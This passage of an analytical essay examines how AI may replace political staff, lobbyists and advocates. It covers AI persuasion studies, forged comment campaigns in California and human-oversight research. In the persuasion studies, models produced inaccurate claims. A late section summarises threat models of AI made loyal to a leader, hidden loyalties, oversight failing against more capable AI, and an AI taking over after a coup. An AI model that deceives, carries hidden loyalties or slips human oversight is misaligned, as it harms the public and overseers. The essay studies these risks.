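Most political staff have no comparable job protection. Aides to members of Congress generally work at will, so the member can dismiss them at almost any time. Their best protection is the member's trust, which takes years to build and which new recruits haven't earned yet. An office that wants to save money with AI can do so without dismissing anyone, by leaving a junior post empty when somebody moves on. This also closes one of the usual routes into elected office.

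## Are advocates and lobbyists as replaceable as analysts?

Advocates do much of the same research and writing as analysts, and AI can take over that part of their work just as easily. Legislators have copied thousands of bills from interest groups, so they evidently don't mind who writes an advocate's text. But advocates also show officials that the people they speak for care about an issue, and they keep up relationships with those officials. Both tasks depend more on who the advocate is than on how well they write.

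### Producing arguments

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with AI models that were trying to change their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested 19 models on 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for nine minutes on average, then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

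Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Persuasion didn't require an expensive model either. The researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies, which raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. This made it roughly as persuasive as a 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

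The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of 466,769 factual claims were rated accurate, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly, so an advocate who checked the claims might lose little persuasive power.

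A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of four groups of people. AI beat random members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, the best performers in an online persuasion tournament by 5.6 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and been paid to research them. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

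The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when it had to write messages as short as theirs and at the same speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 300 words, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21p per person, while the canvassers increased them by only 7p, even though their firm had raised money for the charity for years.

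These results are bad news for people who persuade strangers by text for a living, but they are weaker evidence about lobbying. The participants were paid to take part in a conversation, whereas a busy legislative aide can stop reading. A lobbying letter is also more like the 200-word messages in the 2025 study than the conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive. The effects also fade in less time than many campaigns for a law take. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

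### Showing that people care

Officials read letters from the public partly to learn how many people care about an issue and how strongly. In 2020 two political scientists, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, tested whether AI could imitate these letters. They sent about 32,000 emails on six issues, including guns and taxes, to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Undergraduates wrote half the emails and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the rest, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Kreps and Kriner reported for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that the reply rates differed by 2% overall and not at all on three issues.

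The experiment compared letters written by GPT-3 with letters written by students, who weren't constituents of the thousands of legislators contacted. Legislators answered both at nearly the same rate, though neither had real constituents behind them. GPT-3 is now very old, and letters from current models would presumably be harder to spot. Some legislators said afterwards that they look for local details, or know their small districts well enough to recognise a false name. A modern model can add local details, and a campaign can use the names of real residents.

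A reply doesn't show that a letter changed anyone's mind, though. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* (2024) describes a congressional staffer who had to answer from 500 to more than 2,000 letters a week for a member from a state where she had never lived, and who often sent generic replies.

### The emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, voted seven to five to reject rules discouraging gas furnaces and water heaters. The board usually gets a handful of comments on an item, but before this vote it received more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

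*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation carried by GovTech, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign but didn't answer questions about who paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which opposed the rules.

The district had become suspicious and contacted some of the senders, roughly 175 according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied, and three of them said they hadn't sent anything. This is strong evidence that some emails were sent without permission, but five replies are far too few to estimate how many.

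It is even less clear what AI did. The newspaper's report says nobody knows how the campaign used AI, although the headline calls the comments AI-generated. The district never established that the campaign used AI at all. CiviClick didn't answer the newspaper's questions, but its chief executive told the website Campaigns & Elections that the company had contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages. That would be a response rate of about 4%, which real people could have produced by clicking on a prepared letter.

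We can't be sure that the emails decided the vote, either. Insiders at the agency thought the emails almost certainly influenced it, and the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and Klink said that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people took part in the meeting, and many of those who opposed the rules were worried about the cost.

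A similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area gives clearer evidence of forgery. A watchdog group used a public records request to obtain 85 emails sent to board members of the region's air district through another platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten had been sent in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that supports the rules. One of them, Anthony Clewis, said that his letter "was forged" and that he never wrote it.

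State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate both campaigns, and CleanTechnica (2026) reported in March that their funders were still unknown. In October, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for the emails in the Bay Area campaign, and that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. But the 85 emails were already public by March, so the donation doesn't show that Chevron paid for them. Neither Chevron nor the council explained what the money was for.

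Agencies still do little to check who is writing to them. The South Coast district looked for suspicious language and metadata before it contacted senders, and by mid-2026 it was only considering a system to verify that every commenter is human. Such a system wouldn't show whether the commenter lives in the district. Planning experts suggest asking for a ZIP code, which protects privacy better than requiring an identity document but wouldn't stop a campaign that already has residents' names and addresses. Asking the named person to confirm the message is a more direct test, but most of the people the district contacted didn't reply.

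### Standing without authorship

Anthony Clewis would have had just as strong a complaint if a human had forged his letter, and none if he had asked a chatbot to write one and sent it himself. To have standing, advocates don't have to write their own words, but they must be who they say they are or really represent the people they claim to represent.

California has now written much of this into law. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1159 by 74 to 0 and 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" or "member of the public" for the purposes of the state's main laws on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. An AI agent therefore has no right of its own to comment on a rule or request a document. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that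 a real person has contacted an agency.

The law lets people use AI for their own dealings with government, including to write what they submit, as long as the amount is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), notes that such tools can help people with disabilities take part. A resident who uses AI to write one objection is clearly within the limit, but the law doesn't specify how many would be too many.

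Companies still count as persons under these laws, so Chevron can comment in its own name. The legislature justified excluding AI partly by saying that it lacks consciousness and moral agency, but a corporation presumably lacks consciousness too. In practice, standing requires a real person or a recognised organisation, and somebody who can be held to what they say, but a human doesn't have to do the speaking.

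Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud. They have a point about fraud. The law lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee's analysis describes these as tools for audio, images and video. The disputed comments were emails. Even a perfect detector of AI text couldn't tell a forged letter from one that a resident had asked a chatbot to write.

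The California law targets invented support but does not restrict paid organising. A company can still pay consultants to find residents who agree with it and make it easy for them to write in. The line "Public comment is not for sale in California," which Senator Christopher Cabaldon's office used to promote the bill, therefore goes too far.

### Relationships with officials

Lobbyists expect personal contact to keep AI from replacing them. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises* (2023) reports that several already used AI for research, client memos and following hearings. Andy Rosenberg, who co-founded a lobbying firm, said that "AI will never replace the human element of lobbying". Joseph Hoefer said he would rather have three or four meetings in person than ten online, and Rich Gold stressed the ability to walk into a room and read the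 audience within seconds.

Lobbyists have an obvious interest in saying this, and they said it when AI was much less capable than it is now. One of them, Paul Miller, also worried that companies would want smaller lobbying teams. If senior partners still hold the meetings but AI writes the memos, firms need fewer junior staff to write them.

There is better evidence that lobbyists' relationships have been worth money. The economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost about a quarter of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying largely for access to the senator.

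Congressional offices also say that personal contact works, particularly with constituents. In surveys during the 2010s by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises those offices, more than nine in ten staff said that a visit from a constituent would have at least some influence on an undecided member. Individually written emails scored nearly as well, and identical form letters did much worse. Staff may be wrong about what works, and they answered at a time when a person usually wrote each individual email. AI can now write thousands of different emails for little more than the cost of a form letter, so I expect the gap between emails and visits has grown, although I know of no recent survey that shows it.

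A human lobbyist who misleads an aide may also lose access to that aide. Partners in the persuasion experiments did not face this risk, since participants could hardly tell which of them were giving false information and never dealt with the same partner again. An AI system working for a named client could carry a similar risk if the client lost access for the system's mistakes, so this is a reason to insist on an identifiable client more than on a human lobbyist.

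Officials also may not always prefer human company. Participants in the donation experiment rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But the participants and canvassers were strangers talking by text, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. Nobody has run a comparable test with lobbyists and officials who have known each other for years.

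### Why standing is weaker than office

An advocate's standing protects them from replacement by AI much less than a minister's office protects the minister. A treaty signed without authority doesn't normally bind a country, but a board's vote is still valid if one of the comments it received was forged, because comments have no legal force. Officials can also listen to a real constituent and then ignore them, whereas nobody can ignore a minister's valid order.

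Standing also belongs mainly to the people an advocate represents. A trade association can replace its lobbyist with AI-written letters under its own name and still have the same claim to be heard. Constituents can't be replaced in this way, but being a constituent isn't a job. Hired lobbyists therefore remain at risk of replacement, however much trust they have built up.

Easily generated text could still make verified people more valuable. Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public engagement has always required some effort, which helps officials judge how much people care. If a letter takes almost no effort to write with AI, officials learn very little from it about how much the sender cares. Attending a meeting still takes an evening, so an organisation that can bring fifty identifiable members to a hearing has evidence of commitment that a rival with 20,000 emails may lack. On this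 view, AI hurts advocates who mainly write letters but helps organisers who know their members.

Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club fears a worse outcome, in which fake comments make all comments less credible and new checks discourage real people from taking part. Carers, shift workers and people with disabilities would find it hardest to attend in person, and agencies moved participation online partly for their benefit. If verified attendance comes to matter most, well-funded groups can also pay to bus in their supporters.

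Exposing fake supporters doesn't necessarily defeat their cause, either. The forged emails had been public for months when the Bay Area board decided on 4 November 2026 to keep its water heater rule but delay it by a year and exempt low-income owners and some hard-to-convert properties, according to the Bay Area Air District's *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026). The worry about cost was real even though some of the emails were fake. The board's chair thanked residents, contractors and local governments for taking part, and said the board itself had raised questions about cost in May.

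## How much power stays with the official when the advisers are AI?

A minister's order is binding even if the minister signed it without reading it. Reserving a post for humans may not preserve its value, because officials who approve whatever an AI system proposes keep their formal authority but lose their real influence. This could happen without any change in the law, and voters might not notice.

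### Bagehot's monarch

Something similar has already happened to the British Crown. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided the country's institutions into "dignified" parts, such as the monarch, which win the public's reverence, and "efficient" parts, such as the cabinet, which govern. He wrote that Queen Victoria would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her. Bills still need royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708.

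In Bagehot's account, the monarch kept the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn, which are the rights of an adviser. Ministers began as the Crown's advisers, but over time the two swapped roles, while official documents still described the monarch as the one who decides.

Bagehot thought the dignified part of the constitution was useful because reverence for the Queen helped people accept a government they knew little about. Elected politicians could do the same for AI if people who would reject a law written by AI accepted it once a legislature had passed it. But the Crown lost its power to a cabinet that the House of Commons could dismiss, whereas voters can't dismiss an AI system or the company that trains it.

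Some researchers expect human influence to fade in this way across society. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a follow-up by one co-author, proposes studying the mostly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy and predicts that human influence won't hold up by default. That prediction is a guess, and one commenter replied that they couldn't form a coherent picture of how the process would work.

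### Staff already shape decisions

Officials with human advisers don't have full control either. A 2016 study by the political scientists Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan found that members of Congress whose offices exchanged senior staff behaved more alike than their other characteristics would predict. This suggests that senior staff influence how members behave, rather than only carrying out their instructions.

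Staff also tell members what voters want, and they are often wrong. In August 2016, for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) asked the top policy aides in congressional offices to estimate what percentage of people in their member's district or state supported each of five policies. They compared these guesses with estimates of actual opinion, which came mostly from a national survey of about 50,000 people and a statistical model that adjusts for each area's population.

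Support for background checks on gun sales was at least 73% in every district, but 91% of aides underestimated it in their own area, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

More experienced aides did no better. Aides whose members faced close elections had the most to gain from knowing what voters thought, but in general they did no better either. Aides' guesses leaned towards their own opinions. The guesses of aides who supported a policy differed from those of aides who opposed it by 17 to 36 percentage points, depending on the policy.

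Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups also made larger errors. To test one possible cause, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine letters about a bill. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of aides thought they were very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group.

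The survey had only 101 respondents, a response rate of 9.6%, and each version of the letter experiment reached 17 to 36 of them. The survey also measured what aides believed rather than how their beliefs affected votes. But more than 80% said constituents' opinions or messages were very important to the advice they gave, so a member who follows that advice is probably acting on some of these mistakes.

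This weakens the case against AI advisers. An AI system with access to good polling could probably describe a district better than most of these aides did. But AI advisers' mistakes might be more alike across offices. Democratic and Republican aides were wrong about health care in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancelled out across Congress. If most offices used the same two or three models, a mistake in one model could mislead members of both parties.

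Staff also help decide whose opinions reach a member of Congress. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, found that congressional offices ask stakeholders for their views as well as waiting for messages. An AI system that chose whom to ask would have a good deal of influence even before it gave any advice.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty American government policies now do so, citing a count by the technology policy researcher Ben Green. Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect, and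 that the policies then make things worse by making faulty systems look safe and shifting blame onto the reviewer. He proposed that agencies should have to present evidence that both the system and the human review work before using either, and that the public should be able to examine it.

Newer experiments mostly support his first point. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), gave people puzzles that have a tempting but wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to answer some of the puzzles incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and about 15 points lower when they were wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even when it misled them. Paying people for correct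 answers and telling them how they had done made them more careful, but the assistant still misled some of them.

Hiring is closer to government work. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for interviews. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

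People may defer just as much to human experts, however. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands in experiments published in 2023, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a person. The experiments used simple scores rather than a chatbot that can generate arguments for its advice, so people might defer more to current systems.

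Deferring to an AI adviser is sometimes the right choice. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to reduce accuracy. A conscientious minister might therefore stop overruling an AI adviser after finding that most of the minister's own corrections had been wrong. The minister would lose influence as a result, and the case for deferring would get stronger as AI improved.

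These experiments differ from a cabinet meeting because participants had little at stake, no rival advisers and no long experience with the problem. The puzzles also had correct answers, whereas a minister deciding between a hospital and a railway has to judge whose needs matter more. Politicians have strong opinions about such questions and may defer to AI advisers less on them than on technical ones.

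### Deciding well and taking the blame

Policymakers often require a human without specifying what the human is for. Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering phrase about what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers notice that an algorithm does something badly and add a person to fix it, without asking whether a person working with that algorithm can fix it. The paper identifies nine roles that a human in the loop might play. The last column of this table applies them to a minister who signs an AI-drafted decision without thinking about it.

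| Role | What the person is there to do | Does the minister fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and adapt the result to the case | No |
| Resilience | Step in or shut the system down when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Only by repeating the system's reasons |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Only while they don't know |
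| Accountability | Take responsibility or legal liability | Yes |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that someone has acted on a concern | In appearance |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A little |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | Yes |
| Interface | Help people use or deal with the system | No |

A minister who approves everything an AI system recommends still holds office and can be blamed for mistakes, but can't correct them. Democracies normally expect the person who takes the blame to have been able to prevent the mistake. If voters remove the minister, the next one will probably approve the same things. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

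The law rarely checks whether the human had any real influence. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that the law offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of that intervention. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation in government would count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. But the ruling protects individuals whose data a company or agency processes, so it doesn't apply to lawmaking.

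Crootof and colleagues take no position on when a human should decide, but they recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, as governments do with railways and nuclear reactors. For a minister's office, this might mean testing how often the minister catches a planted error. Few ministers would like being tested, but the results would be better evidence of their influence than a signature is.

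### What officials can still do

Officials have at least three ways to keep influence over an AI adviser. They can set its goals, compare it with other advisers and reject its proposals.

**Setting goals.** A minister who tells an AI system to shorten hospital waiting lists without raising taxes has made an important political choice, even if the system works out the details. Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, expects political posts to gain value for roughly this reason. But advice can also change people's goals. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2025), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about topics such as the death penalty with an AI that suggested text favouring one side. The participants' opinions moved towards that side, even when they were warned about the bias. An official who develops a policy over months of conversation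 with an AI system may not be able to say which goals they started with.

**Comparing advisers.** An official can ask several models the same question, or ask one to criticise another's advice, which is much cheaper than hiring a second team of analysts. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A human adviser who knows the subject, or a group the policy would hurt, may therefore be a more useful critic than another model.

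**Rejecting proposals.** A veto gives an official some power, but less than it might seem. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed why in 1978, in a model of someone who can only accept or reject a proposal. Suppose a government spends £50 million on flood defences and the minister would like to spend £80 million. Rejecting a proposal leaves spending £30 million below what the minister wants, so the minister is better off accepting anything below £110 million. In general, if current spending is *q* and the minister prefers a higher amount *v*, the most the minister will accept is

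2*v* − *q*

An adviser who wants to spend as much as possible can therefore propose almost £110 million and get it. The veto rules out £150 million, but the adviser chooses the final figure.

The result no longer holds if the minister can amend the proposal, because the minister would then change the figure to £80 million. Most officials can ask for changes, so the model is a worst case. But an official needs a rough idea of the alternatives to amend a proposal, and one who relies on AI for everything may not have that. The adviser's extra power in the model also depends on having a different goal from the minister. An AI system that really shares the minister's goal would propose £80 million itself, which is one reason it matters who trains and instructs the system.

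AI could also increase the real influence of officials who currently have little help. New Hampshire pays its 400 state representatives $100 a year and gives most of them no personal staff. Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that state legislators relied more on business-backed model bills when they had less time, staff and experience. Such a legislator has less need for a lobbyist's analysis if a chatbot can provide a decent one. For these legislators, AI should be compared with the lobbyist, since they never had a team of neutral experts.

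But lobbyists have the same tools and can use them to produce more proposals than a legislator has time to check, even with AI's help. The companies that make the chatbots also have their own interests. A legislator who asks a chatbot how strictly to regulate chatbots is taking advice from a product of the industry being regulated. The company may not have biased the answer deliberately, but the legislator has no easy way to find out.

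All of these replies assume that officials can tell whether the advice is good. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislatures can safely delegate power to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor the results and take the power back. If AI became vastly more capable than people, it could understand officials far better than they understood it. Separate safeguards, such as accountability and the power to correct or shut down the system, would then start to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to oversee the AI.

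Rost's argument is about an AI with binding authority, so it applies to an adviser only if officials have stopped rejecting its advice. Rost also takes a partial answer to it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. People can reasonably follow an authority whose reasoning they don't understand if they can check its record, much as they rely on a weather forecast. But people can check a forecast within days, while the effects of a pension reform take decades to appear, and nobody sees what the rejected alternative would have done.

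### When the staff can't refuse

An official can also become too powerful with AI advisers. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI as capable as people at all kinds of decisions could upset the balance between state and society. The state could lose legitimacy and control as private groups gained capabilities, or it could become despotic through surveillance and control. One way it could become despotic is by automating the discretionary decisions that civil servants now make.

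Discretion includes the choice not to cooperate. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. The third official in line carried out the order, but the refusals turned the dismissal into a national crisis. Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks and resigned the following August.

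Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, uses this episode as an example of a check on leaders that AI could remove. The argument has five steps:

1. No leader can act alone. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and other workers to cooperate.
2. Some of these people will refuse an order they think is wrong, or expose it. A leader who wants to break the law therefore has to win over enough of them first.
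3. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs, and its developers could make it loyal to a single person.
4. Leaders would want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, such as getting their policies carried out, and could push for them during a war or other emergency when scrutiny is weak.
5. A leader who no longer needed human cooperation could then misuse the state's powers against opponents, or even seize power outright, with much less risk of being stopped.

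The most serious version involves armies of robots and depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. But Forethought also describes a slower version that mainly changes government offices. States rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent's taxes and permits while leaving supporters alone. Each investigation might be lawful on its own, so a system trained only to refuse illegal orders could carry out all of them, whereas a human tax inspector might notice that the targets were all the leader's opponents.

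#### Proposed safeguards

Forethought recommends writing rules into the documents developers use to train AI systems and into their contracts with governments. Government AI should follow the law and not serve a party's interests. Militaries should buy AI from several companies, and no single person should be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. Independent auditors should check whether developers have given a system a hidden loyalty, meaning a secret purpose it pursues while appearing to serve its users.

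Other safeguards are meant to replace the human witness. Agencies and developers would log how officials use AI and have several people review the logs. Legislators from all major parties would have access to powerful AI systems so they could scrutinise a government that uses such systems. AI systems would alert independent outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup.

#### Would AI be a worse check than people?

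Human staff are not a very reliable check on a leader. Many officials have carried out terrible orders, and an employee with a mortgage has good reasons not to resign, whereas an AI system has no salary to lose. A leader can keep dismissing human staff until somebody agrees to an unlawful order, but an AI system could refuse it in every office at once if its developers trained it well. Forethought accepts that AI won't be slavishly loyal by default, and expects public pressure for systems that obey the law.

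The same uniformity makes AI a fragile check. A leader trying to corrupt ten thousand civil servants must persuade or frighten many of them, but one change to a widely used model could affect every office that runs it. AI systems also usually know less about the situation than people on the spot, such as Richardson, who already knew that the prosecutor was investigating the president. Forethought notes that someone could give AI systems false information about recent events.

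It is also hard to say when an AI system should refuse. During a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires. If a committee settles such questions for every AI system in government, whoever controls the committee gains much of the power that the rule was supposed to spread out. Human staff face the same uncertainty, but they resolve it in thousands of separate decisions, so the outcome is harder for anyone to control.

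#### Elected leaders and obstructive officials

Some people would welcome staff who couldn't refuse orders. Voters choose leaders to carry out policies, and civil servants who quietly delay a lawful policy frustrate that choice. Weber, too, expected officials to obey in the end. On this view, obedient AI would strengthen democracy by giving elected politicians more real influence.

That is a good argument for AI that carries out lawful orders faithfully, but not for AI that also carries out unlawful ones. The distinction is clearest in cases like a blatant attempt to cancel an election. Lawful orders with an improper purpose, such as the selective tax investigations, are harder. A civil servant who leaks them may be protecting democracy or may just dislike the government, and outsiders often can't tell which until they see the documents. Exposing such an order has an advantage over refusing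 it, because courts, journalists and voters can then judge the order instead of leaving the judgment to the official.

Exposing an order also takes far fewer people than blocking it. Refusal blocks an order only if nearly everyone who could carry it out refuses, as Nixon's third choice showed, but one person with evidence may be enough to expose it. An agency that replaced nine-tenths of its staff with AI could therefore lose most of its ability to block an order but keep some of its ability to expose one, if the remaining staff could see what the AI was doing.

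#### Could a leader just remove the safeguards?

A leader determined to seize power would try to weaken these rules first. Forethought replies that governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own, and that some leaders will try to seize power only if they get an easy opportunity. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to support the rules, since none of them can be sure who will control the systems later. Forethought compares this with the US presidents who followed George Washington's example by not seeking a third term. The point about suppliers seems weaker for a government that builds its own AI, because it would have no supplier to enforce the terms.

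A leader whose coup succeeded might not stay in control for long, either. One reader, commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, argues that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would make it easier for the AI to take over. This gives leaders another reason to keep human staff, although an overconfident leader might ignore it.

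#### Which staff matter most as a check

If this argument is right, the staff most worth keeping are those whose cooperation a leader would need to abuse power, such as soldiers, prosecutors, tax inspectors and election officials, even if others are better writers or analysts. Forethought is especially concerned about electoral commissions and other bodies that exist to check the executive. Some of these people already hold protected roles, but many of their subordinates hold exposed ones. New York's law against displacing state employees with AI may accidentally preserve part of this check by keeping potential witnesses in their jobs.

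A legislature could do the same deliberately by requiring a person to approve each criminal charge or each removal of names from the voter roll. The approval would be only a formality unless that person had access to the evidence, enough time to examine it and protection from dismissal for refusing.

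## How many protected posts are there, and who gets them?

Very few people who work in government hold a protected post. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) counts 541 members of Congress, including six from the territories and the District of Columbia who can't vote on the final passage of bills. The states have 7,386 legislators, and about 1,300 federal posts need the Senate's consent. Britain has 650 MPs and roughly 120 ministers, most of whom are also MPs.

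The table compares some of these posts with the people who advise or work for their holders. The staff and lobbyist figures are approximate.

| Decision-makers | Number | Advisers and staff | Number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 541 | Congressional staff | 15,000 | 28 to 1 |
| Members of Congress | 541 | Registered federal lobbyists | 13,000 | 24 to 1 |
| State legislators | 7,386 | State legislative staff | 30,000 | 4 to 1 |
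| Senate-confirmed officials | 1,300 | Executive branch staff | 3 million | 2,300 to 1 |
| British ministers | 120 | Civil servants | 550,000 | 4,600 to 1 |

The last two ratios greatly overstate the number of advisers. The three million figure comes from a career guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, and includes people who nurse veterans or inspect cargo. The first two ratios come closer to counting people who try to shape decisions. According to *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026), six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 people. Britain has no comparable total because its statutory register covers consultant lobbyists but not in-house lobbyists at companies or charities.

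Protected posts are much more common at the local level. When the US Census Bureau last counted elected officials, in 1992, it found 513,200, about 96% of them in local government. A school board seat is usually as closed to AI as a Senate seat, but few protected posts have any power over AI companies.

### How members of Congress got there

The Congressional Research Service also lists what members did before they were elected. Many people appear in more than one row of this table.

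| Earlier experience | Members | Share of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| State or territorial legislator | 251 | 46% |
| Practising lawyer | about 180 | 34% |
| Business owner, founder or executive | at least 163 | 30% |
| Military service | 98 | 18% |
| Congressional staff | at least 91 | 17% |
| Mayor | 38 | 7% |
| Engineer | 10 | 2% |

The 17% figure understates how many members had worked for other politicians, because it leaves out people who worked only for governors, state legislators or campaigns. Even so, people most often prepare for elected office by holding another one. Before reaching Congress, 70% of representatives and 82% of senators had held elected office at the local, state or federal level.

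Working in politics has become a more common background for British MPs too. The share of main-party MPs who had been politicians or political organisers rose from about 3% in 1979 to 17% in 2015, according to House of Commons Library figures. The match with the American 17% is a coincidence. The British figures count only one occupation per MP, so they miss someone who spent two years as a researcher and then fifteen as a solicitor.

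Most people also wait a long time for a seat. Representatives first elected in 2024 were 50 years old on average, and new senators were 55. A 25-year-old who joins a congressional office today would turn 50 in about 2051.

### Odds and costs

In the early 2010s, 80,000 Hours published estimates of an ambitious graduate's chances of reaching high office, based partly on where past officeholders had studied. Those estimates are now mainly of historical interest. The current 80,000 Hours guide, *AI policy in the US government*, discusses how to get in but doesn't estimate the chances.

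According to figures in Ballotpedia's *119th United States Congress*, the last five Congresses each brought in an average of 70 new representatives and about nine new senators, or roughly 40 people a year. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so a given 18-year-old's chance of ever sitting in Congress is around 1 in 100,000.

Congressional staff have much better odds. If 17% of new members are former aides, six or seven former aides enter Congress each year. If aides stay for four years on average, which is a guess, about 3,750 of the 15,000 leave annually, so each aide's chance is roughly 1 in 570. Most aides never run, so the odds for those who do must be better still. But the job may not cause the difference, because people who want to be in Congress are more likely to become aides.

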